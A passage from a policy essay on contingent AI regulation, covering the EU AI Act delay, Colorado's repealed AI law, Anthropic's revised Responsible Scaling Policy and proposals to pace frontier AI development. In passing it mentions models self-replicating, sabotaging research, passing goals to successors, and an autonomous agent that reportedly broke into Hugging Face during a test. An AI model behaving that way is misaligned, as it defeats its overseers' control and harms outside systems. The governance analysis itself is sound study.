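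The condition left a lot to the Commission's judgement. The measures "may include" standards, technical specifications adopted by the Commission, and the Commission's own guidelines, but no particular document had to exist. The Commission could have met the condition with its own guidelines, or delayed meeting it by finding them inadequate. In slides presented to national officials in December 2025, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission described its role as merely assessing and confirming a fact, so that the decision would be neither a delegated nor an implementing act. The decision would therefore have avoided the objection period that applies when the Commission changes the compute threshold.

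The law could have used a more verifiable trigger by listing the necessary harmonised standards and starting the countdown once the EU had published references to all of them in its Official Journal, where anyone could check. But a single late standard would then have delayed the countdown, and the standards organisations would have gained the control over the start date that the Commission had reserved for itself.

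The Commission did not compare such alternatives in an impact assessment. It considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth testing against each other. This is hard to accept, since simply moving the dates was an obvious option, and the first question in the Commission's slides is why it had not done so. The EU's guidelines call for an assessment whenever the Commission can choose between policy options, as Niestadt (2026) points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

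### Why Parliament and Council chose fixed dates

Industry groups disagreed about what should trigger the start of the rules. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start tied to standards and official guidance. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted the Commission's two latest possible start dates to apply regardless of the standards.

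CCIA Europe's position makes sense for any company that wants a late and certain start. Under the formula, the trigger could make the rules start earlier than December 2, 2027 but never later, so fixing that date rules out an earlier start and makes planning easier. SME United wanted a guarantee that the rules would not start before the standards existed, which the Commission's proposal didn't offer either. The people whom high-risk systems might harm had the most to gain from the trigger, because an early decision would have protected them up to ten months sooner.

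The EU's data protection authorities worried that the delay would harm fundamental rights while the technology was changing fast, and they doubted that a movable deadline was compatible with legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith. They asked legislators to reconsider the postponement and keep any delay as short as possible, according to another firm, Abreu Advogados.

On March 13, 2026, the Council, which represents the national governments, backed fixed dates. Two parliamentary committees did the same on March 18, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament followed on March 26. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows the Commission's clause next to the amendments that delete the decision and both countdowns. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026)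 reports that Parliament wanted predictability and legal certainty.

Negotiators dropped the trigger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start at December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems in products, the dates that the Commission had meant as a last resort. The regulation replaces the condition with an instruction that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, to ensure legal certainty and "avoid further delays". But this instruction is in a recital, the explanatory part of an EU law, which does not by itself create an obligation, and the start date stays the same if the Commission is late again.

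According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026, and the regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline. If the negotiations had continued into August, the original rules would have applied in full, whether or not standards were ready. A fixed date puts pressure on those who want to change it, because the rules take effect if nobody acts.

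### What a postponement teaches

Under the Commission's proposal, a company could have been sure of little beyond six months' notice and a latest date. Its best source of information about the start date would have been the progress of the standards and guidelines, which the Commission promised to report on. The Commission also named June 2, 2027 as a milestone. Without a decision by then, the latest date for stand-alone systems would apply, because the six-month notice period could no longer end before it.

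The Commission had a stake in how it judged its own readiness. An early decision would have brought forward supervisory work for which it was requesting the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could transfer from other tasks. But it might equally have wanted to show that its guidelines were good enough. Companies had some influence too, since industry experts help to write European standards, and a company that wanted a late start had little reason to hurry them. The latest dates limited what anyone could gain by stalling. Without them, stalling on the standards could have delayed the rules indefinitely.

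The start date matters even to companies that never break the rules, because of an exemption for older products. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment system that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years. Companies can plan launches around a fixed date, and a six-month countdown would have let them do the same. Each month of delay lets more systems qualify for this exemption, so a postponement still has effects after it ends.

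Companies also learn from it how firm the next deadline is. Suppose that preparing for the rules costs a company 10 units. If it does not prepare, it loses 30 when the deadline holds, through rushed work and lost sales, and nothing when the deadline moves. With q as the probability of a postponement, preparing is worthwhile if

10 < 30(1 − q),

that is, if q is below two thirds. A company that puts q at 20 percent compares a cost of 10 with an expected loss of 24 and prepares. After watching one deadline move, it may put q at 70 percent, which reduces the expected loss to 9, and then it waits. If many companies wait, holding to the deadline becomes more disruptive and another postponement more tempting, which is the time inconsistency described earlier. The companies that did prepare for August 2026 have meanwhile paid for work that they could have put off.

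The EU's example gives companies some reason to raise q. The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on high-risk systems, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing, and they got sixteen months for stand-alone systems. In its slides, the Commission addressed what would happen if the standards were still not ready by December 2027. It said that it was preparing guidelines to bridge the gap and that standards are voluntary anyway. Its spokesperson had made the same argument in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed the first postponement.

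Still, a company would be rash to count on a second delay. The lack of standards was a real problem, and the case for more time will be much weaker if they are ready by late 2027. A good contingent deadline would have named the standards and allowed a delay only while they were missing, so that companies would have known the date was firm once the standards were published. Because the fixed date has already moved once, for reasons the law did not specify in advance, companies have to guess which other reasons might be enough to move it again.

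### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's legislature set a fixed start date with no trigger and later abandoned most of the rule. SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care and conduct annual impact assessments. The law was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the law since the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

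Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and on April 24, 2026, two months before the new date, the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. It was the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. The legal news site LawFuel reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement three days later at the parties' joint request. The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, so no company ever had to comply with the original law.

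The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It omits the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It is due to start on January 1, 2027, although xAI's lawsuit might delay that too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A company could have been given three different start dates depending on when it asked its lawyers, and one that spent 2025 building an impact assessment process for Colorado wasted at least some of that money.

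The postponement does not fully explain the repeal, because the lawsuit and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws might have defeated even a law already in force. But a law that has not taken effect has few defenders with something to lose, because no consumer has used the rights it grants and no company has paid for the systems it requires. Delays in one place also encourage delays elsewhere. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the EU's decision to postpone its rules as one sign of the worries about overregulation that led Colorado to change course.

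### Statutes that adjust themselves

The EU's trigger would have adjusted only a start date. Skladany's essay *Adaptive AI Laws*, in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology Digest, proposes that legislatures make the content of AI law depend on future conditions too. They would pass statutes now with provisions for different conditions, and those provisions would take effect automatically.

The proposal combines three devices. A *decision tree* sets out different policies for different outcomes. If AI leads to job losses, for example, the law might provide extra unemployment benefits or a universal wage. If it leads to job growth, the law might improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies. A *sliding scale* adjusts a requirement by degrees, as with a tax on the wealthy that rises with income inequality. A *trigger* brings a rule into force when a condition is met. For instance, a law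 might forbid developers to train models on material about human psychological weaknesses once models reach a certain benchmark score. Skladany also proposes that legislators consider future bans, for example on letting AI systems both design biological agents and make them in automated laboratories.

According to Skladany, such laws would let legislators act before a problem becomes hard to stop, without guessing what will happen. AI companies would also know in advance how their obligations will change. A legislature could pass all of these laws today, even if very little in them applied immediately.

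Thirteen American states had laws ready to ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which it did in June 2022. Mississippi's ban took effect ten days after the state's attorney general certified the ruling, a process much like the Commission's decision and countdown. The trigger worked quickly because a Supreme Court ruling is public and nobody has to measure it.

A closer parallel to Skladany's employment example is the US federal programme of extended unemployment benefits, begun in 1970. Its standard trigger adds up to 13 weeks of benefits in a state where the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its level in the same weeks of the previous two years. Both conditions are clear and easy to verify, but the drafters had not foreseen a long slump. By 2010, after the financial crisis, unemployment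 had been high for so long that it no longer exceeded its recent level by 20 percent. States faced losing the extra weeks while jobs were still scarce, and Congress had to let them compare with three earlier years instead.

For AI, the condition is often vague. Suppose a law provides extra benefits once AI has eliminated 2 percent of a state's jobs. Employment falls by 3 percent, and economists attribute anything from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points of this to AI. Both sides can go to court with respectable evidence. The legislature can avoid the dispute by using total employment, which statisticians already measure, but an ordinary recession could then trigger the benefits too. That is acceptable for unemployment benefits, since people who lose their jobs in a recession also need them, but a recession would be a poor reason to ban a model.

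Some effects also take a long time to appear. Skladany suggests restricting children's access to AI if it proves as harmful to their education as social media. Researchers needed years to establish the effects of social media. If they took as long with AI, the models they studied would be long out of date by the time they finished.

A sliding scale makes disputes less bitter because less depends on each one. If a state grants 13 extra weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 6.5 percent, every claimant gets 13 more weeks at a measured rate of 6.6 percent than at 6.4. If it grants one week for each tenth of a point above 6 percent, the same difference adds two weeks. But many safety requirements do not come in small steps, since a company either releases a model or does not.

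The possibility of repeal seems to be the hardest objection to answer. Skladany promises companies a stable legal framework and also assures legislators that they can change it at any time. The framework will be stable only if legislators rarely change it, and they will be most tempted to do so when a costly provision is about to take effect. The Budget Control Act of 2011 ordered automatic spending cuts if a congressional committee failed to agree on $1.2 trillion in savings. The committee failed, but Congress delayed the cuts by two months and then eased the spending limits in four later budget deals. The automatic rule still led to large cuts in 2013, and each change required a new majority. But anyone who planned on the cuts as written would have been wrong almost every year.

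Skladany sees a private version of these triggers in the pledges by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to adopt certain safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities. Skladany welcomes the pledges but considers them insufficient because they do not bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

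## Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell behind

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to make such a pledge. On September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan to prevent its AI models from directly causing catastrophes with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever it could not provide the safeguards they required. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, describes this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The commitment was state-contingent, but Anthropic itself measured the trigger and could rewrite the rule.

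### Levels, tests and the pause

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed its 2023 models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

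Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that hackers and terrorist groups were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing the model, the company had to have leading experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get serious help causing a catastrophe, and the experts had to fail. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

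A model can become more capable between tests, so Anthropic planned a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better methods as extra computation, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. If the warning comes at 1 unit and the danger at 6, a model tested at 0.99 falls just short of the warning level and is next tested at just under 4, still a factor of 1.5 below the danger. Because effective compute includes better methods, this schedule did not go out of date as quickly as the legal compute thresholds do.

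If a test produced a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or once it had found that the warning was a false alarm and revised the tests. If the model was already past the danger level, the company had to lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This would make a later stop less costly, as keeping a fallback did for the customers in the earlier worked example.

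Anthropic said it might substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them. To avoid a race to the bottom, a footnote ruled out judging a model's risk against what other companies' models already made possible. But the board of directors could amend any part of the policy, including the promise to pause, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board.

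### The first trigger, in May 2025

By the time a model came near ASL-3, Anthropic had changed the rule three times. In a review of the first year, Anthropic reported several lapses: it had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. Version 2.0 (October 2024) extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could calculate it with confidence. Version 2.1 (March 2025) dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below it.

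Version 2.0 also made one part of the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold. Under this rule, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which it released on May 22, 2025. It had not established that the model could give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Kaplan told TIME that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

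In this case the trigger worked without proof. However, it was an easy case, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic could release the model anyway, so nobody learned whether the company would have held back a finished model for months. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It explained that attackers were more likely to get the dangerous knowledge by tricking a released model than by stealing one. Obsolete objected that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without the full definition of ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added that it had defined capability thresholds for the next level, though not the detailed warning tests.

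### What version 3 changed

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declines to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

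The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can dramatically accelerate AI research. It recommends that every frontier developer protect such models at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls "not hard commitments", and assesses its models in a Risk Report every three to six months. It will keep its existing ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons whatever rivals do.

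A much narrower promise to delay survives in an appendix. It applies only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology does not trigger it. It also depends on competitors:

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | Promise in 2023 | Promise in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
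| Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models contain the risk | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| At least one such competitor does not contain the risk | Pause until safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |
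| Unclear evidence about competitors | Pause until safeguards are ready | Best judgement |

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop if a competitor had already released a comparable model. That is slightly too harsh, because Anthropic must still match its competitors' safeguards if all of them have strong ones. But a single competitor without strong safeguards releases Anthropic from the promise. If each of four competitors independently has an 80 percent chance of having them, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Even then, the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that they all do. In May 2025, doubt about a model led to stricter safeguards, whereas doubt about competitors now tends to free the company from its duty to delay.

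Anthropic gave three main reasons for the revision. The first was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports the other two reasons. Anthropic argued that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, which made a strict federal law unlikely soon. It also said the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests in biology could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one.

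### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, but it allows an exception of the kind Anthropic rejected in 2023. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

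There is a sound argument for such an exception. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards prevent 100 units of expected harm while its model is the only dangerous one, but reduce its usefulness by the equivalent of 30. Once a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, most attackers will use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards may prevent only 10. A planner who foresaw this would require the safeguards before the rival's release and drop them afterwards. In this sense the clause is another contingency, and Weitzman's ideal contingency message would have to contain many like it.

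OpenAI can still use it as an escape, because OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. The limit on added risk is also weaker if several companies rely on it. If ten companies each raise the risk by 2 percent, each can call its contribution negligible, but together they raise it by about 22 percent. The promise to stay safer than the rival stops companies from endlessly undercutting one another's safeguards, but it lets all of them lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company.

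Even so, OpenAI's exception is easier to defend than Anthropic's appendix in one respect. If OpenAI cannot tell how good a rival's safeguards are, its own requirements stay in force. To use the exception, OpenAI must also make a public claim about a named event, which others can dispute. Anthropic is stricter about the safeguards it already has, since its plan to maintain safeguards against biological and chemical weapons makes no exception for what rivals do.

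### A threshold met without a pause

Some readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause in cases that the appendix did not cover. The company clarified in April that it could. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic goes a little further and states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, though the decision remains at its discretion.

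Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice in five months. Since July, the company has considered the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress to which automation plausibly contributes a lot. A doubled rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in the company's example, it would instead grow 81-fold (9²). The July revision excluded cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing.

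This trigger is extremely hard to measure. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the example above, a factor of 2 gives 81-fold growth, and 1.97 gives 76-fold (9^1.97). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's later estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to be meaningful.

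On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. An expectation can give earlier warning than a measurement but is harder to check. Some of the forecasts are confidential, and the filing gives no dates or amounts. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that full disclosure would show others how to go faster.

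Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the security research, record-keeping, assessments and reports in its plan, but not to a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already finished one item on October 6, an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to add new safeguards before continuing if a model could cause a dramatic acceleration. That threshold depended on what a particular model could do, so it might not have been met yet. But Anthropic would have been close to having to keep its old promise at significant expense for the first time.

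The milder consequence may have made Anthropic more candid, since a company has less reason to dispute a trigger that leads to reports than one that stops its work. In February 2026, when crossing a research threshold still carried mandatory requirements, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. In November, it declared a threshold met based on expectations alone. The filing gave it another motive for candor, because investors can sue over risks that a company hides.

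Anthropic has slowed down since then without having promised to. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check when the work resumes. It concedes that the earlier stock market filing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which the people who run the company would judge for themselves.

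### A broken promise or a sensible update

Critics of version 3.0 think Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before acting on it. But people had relied on the promise, and Mowshowitz argues that going back on it makes later agreements harder to reach, among companies and with governments. In a second post with the same main title, Mowshowitz describes the new policy as a plan of action with no real commitments.

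Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind such policies and later joined Anthropic, supported the revision and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. This is consistent with his earlier article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024), which compared early commitments to the first version of a product that a company releases, tests and improves. On this view, frequent revision is a good sign. A company that waited for a perfect policy might have published nothing until the 2030s.

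Which reading is right depends on whether Anthropic in 2023, had it known what would happen by 2026, would have written the new exceptions itself. If so, the revision is an update that a complete contingent rule would have contained from the start. If not, the company changed its mind because keeping the promise had become burdensome, which is time inconsistency.

Competition was mostly foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise. In 2023 it anticipated that other companies might release dangerous models, and it refused in writing to treat this as an excuse. By its own account, that situation had not arisen when it changed the rule. But Anthropic could not have known how few of its hopes for the policy would come true. It had hoped that similar policies would become industry standards or shape laws. Other companies did copy it, but strict federal law did not follow. A pause is worth less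 if no other company joins it, and this is the best argument for calling the revision an update.

The difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason. Anthropic knew in 2023 that the tests were "fundamentally difficult" and had a procedure for revising them. By May 2025 it had also found a workable approach, applying the safeguards whenever it could not rule out the danger. For automated research, the necessary safeguards may take years to build, so the same approach could mean a very long pause based only on suspicion. But that objection is mainly about the drawbacks of a long pause rather than the difficulty of measurement.

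The timing of costs and benefits also fits time inconsistency. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. A promise to pause attracts such people at once, while the pause, if it comes, costs money years later. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it. A pause that destroyed 1 percent of its value would have cost $40 million in 2023 and $3.8 billion in 2026. Tech Trenches does not claim that the valuation caused Anthropic to remove the promise, and the figures cannot show that it did.

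Anthropic's revisions have mostly loosened the rules about when it may train a model, although they added thresholds for automated research and for state-run weapons programmes. The rules about disclosure have mostly become stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This pattern is consistent with a company that sincerely thinks openness works better than fixed limits, and also with one that prefers duties that don't slow it down.

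Better evidence of Anthropic's motive could come from its internal forecasts from early 2026, which would show whether it expected to reach a threshold before its safeguards were ready. If it did, the promise would soon have required a pause, and the timing of the change would look much worse. Minutes of the board and the Trust would show whether they considered keeping the pause with a narrower exception, such as OpenAI's. The strongest evidence would come from a change in outside conditions. If a law bound all the major developers, or if they all adopted strong safeguards, Anthropic's stated reason would no longer apply. If Anthropic then restored a firm promise to pause, that would support its explanation, but if it gave a new reason not to, that would suggest it had wanted to avoid the burden of pausing.

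Until then, the removal of the pause looks more like time inconsistency than learning, though the changes to the tests do look like learning. The recent delays count in Anthropic's favour, since it is at least willing to make moderate sacrifices. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and people who relied on the 2023 promise could not have known which they would get.

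### If-then commitments as a model for law

Karnofsky set out the general form of the promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay training or release until they are ready. He wanted companies to try such commitments voluntarily first, so that regulators could later enforce versions that had worked. People can support such a commitment without agreeing on how likely the danger is, as with the contingent rule in the earlier worked example.

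GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks, as SB 53 does for large developers, gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate document, so this incentive may not have influenced version 3.0 of its policy.

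A law that set X and Y would remove two of the weaknesses in Anthropic's promise. It would bind domestic rivals too, so a careful company would lose less by stopping, and Anthropic's board could not repeal it. Legislators can still give way, as they did in Brussels and Denver, and a national law does not bind foreign developers. But Karnofsky's proposal answers Anthropic's main objection to acting alone, and the company's revision of its promise can be read as an argument for the proposal.

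The law would still have to specify what happens when nobody can establish X. Suppose 50 novices try to plan how to produce a pathogen with a model's help, and 50 others try without it. Eight succeed with the model and five without it, a difference of 6 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −7 to +19. The model may be useless to them, or it may more than double their chance of success. Whether the safeguards apply then depends on who bears the burden of proof. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic bore it.

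## American proposals of 2026 to slow frontier development

Several American proposals of 2026 go beyond requiring safeguards and would limit how fast developers make their models more capable. Supporters call this *pacing* the frontier. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal test. By early December Congress had passed none of the proposals, and the accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes.

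### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, whose 75 percent estimate Gan uses, published *How to pace the US frontier* on August 5. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four options, which they worked out in about a week and call tentative. They believe the government could impose some form of pacing today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

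The first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it is to require companies to use all their compute for *inference* (running finished models) for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

The second option would let research continue on a small scale. A company would have to spend at least, for example, 70 percent of its compute on inference for customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including training better models. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check these percentages. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so if it used that compute to improve capabilities, it would be giving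 the improvements to its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to judge what counts as safety research, which is often unclear because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

The government would also measure how capable the models are, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the floors accordingly. It would probably have to adjust them often. If the two floors add up to 95 percent and a company doubles its stock of chips from 100,000 to 200,000, the remaining 5 percent grows from 5,000 chips to 10,000. To keep it at 5,000, the regulator would have to raise the combined floors to 97.5 percent.

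The third option limits which models a company may use to automate its own AI research. The group's best guess is a lag of about nine months, so that a model finished in January could start helping with research in October. The lag would slow the feedback loop in which better models help produce still better ones. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the research or pass its own goals to its successor. Lifland and colleagues recommend that the government choose either the floors or the lag.

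The last option is to cap the risk itself, for example at less than 1 percent existential risk a month for each company, with outside assessors judging whether a company stays below the cap. This limit is less strict than it sounds because the risk accumulates each month. Over a year, a single company at the limit would create the 11 percent risk in Gan's example, and five such companies would create a risk of about 45 percent if their risks are independent.

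| Option | Fixed in advance | Left to vary | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No improvement in capabilities | When it ends | That nobody is training or improving frontier models |
| Compute floors | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research, until the next adjustment | Pace of progress and danger | How the company uses its chips |
| Research lag | Nine months | Pace of progress and danger | When training ended and which models the researchers use |
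| Risk ceiling | 1% a month | Pace of progress | The danger itself |

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best option because the others limit only proxies for danger. Under the compute floors, a company that switched to a training method ten times less efficient but much safer would gain nothing and fall behind its rivals. Under a risk ceiling, the switch would lower its assessed risk, and all the companies would have a reason to agree on the safer method. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move ahead sooner, which would allow more time for capable models to help with safety research. The nine-month lag applies equally to demonstrably safe models and dangerous ones.

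The ceiling is also the hardest to enforce, because risk assessment is subjective and good assessors take time to train. Auditors would have to identify which of a company's many exchanges with its models automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues warn that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse a ceiling more easily than a simpler rule. An official who wanted to punish a company could choose assessors who put its risk at 2 percent a month, and the company would struggle to prove that the true figure was 0.5 percent.

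The proposal would therefore begin with the simplest rule, a count of chips, and work towards the ceiling. This makes sense while nobody can measure the risk well, but the plan needs its own trigger, because someone has to decide when assessors have become good enough to replace the chip count. Companies would often gain from the change, so they will want to say that the assessors are already good enough.

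### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's plan of November 30 includes a much shorter version of the research lag. His premise is that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so it is not a fixed probability. He accepts AI as a research assistant but calls it dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. He thinks models cannot do this yet but may soon be able to.

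Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help develop later frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The agency has no stated power to shorten it. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

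A fixed wait before researchers can use a new model slows research more when the model would speed up their work more. Suppose developing the next model would take 12 months of unaided research, and researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the old model's help. If the new model would let them work twice as fast as they would unaided, they finish in 6 months without a wait and 6.75 months with a three-month wait, so the rule delays them by about three weeks. If it would make them ten times as fast, they finish in 1.2 months without a wait and 3.75 months with one. The project then takes about three times as long because of the rule, without anyone having measured the speed of research or changed the rule. With a nine-month wait, they would do all the work with the old model and finish in eight months in both cases.

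The plan's weak point is the phrase "much more capable", which has no numerical test in Diario TI's description. If legislators defined it as a gain of ten points on a capability index, a company could release four models in a row that each gained four points, and be 16 points ahead without ever having waited. Frequent releases are already normal. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Legislators could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

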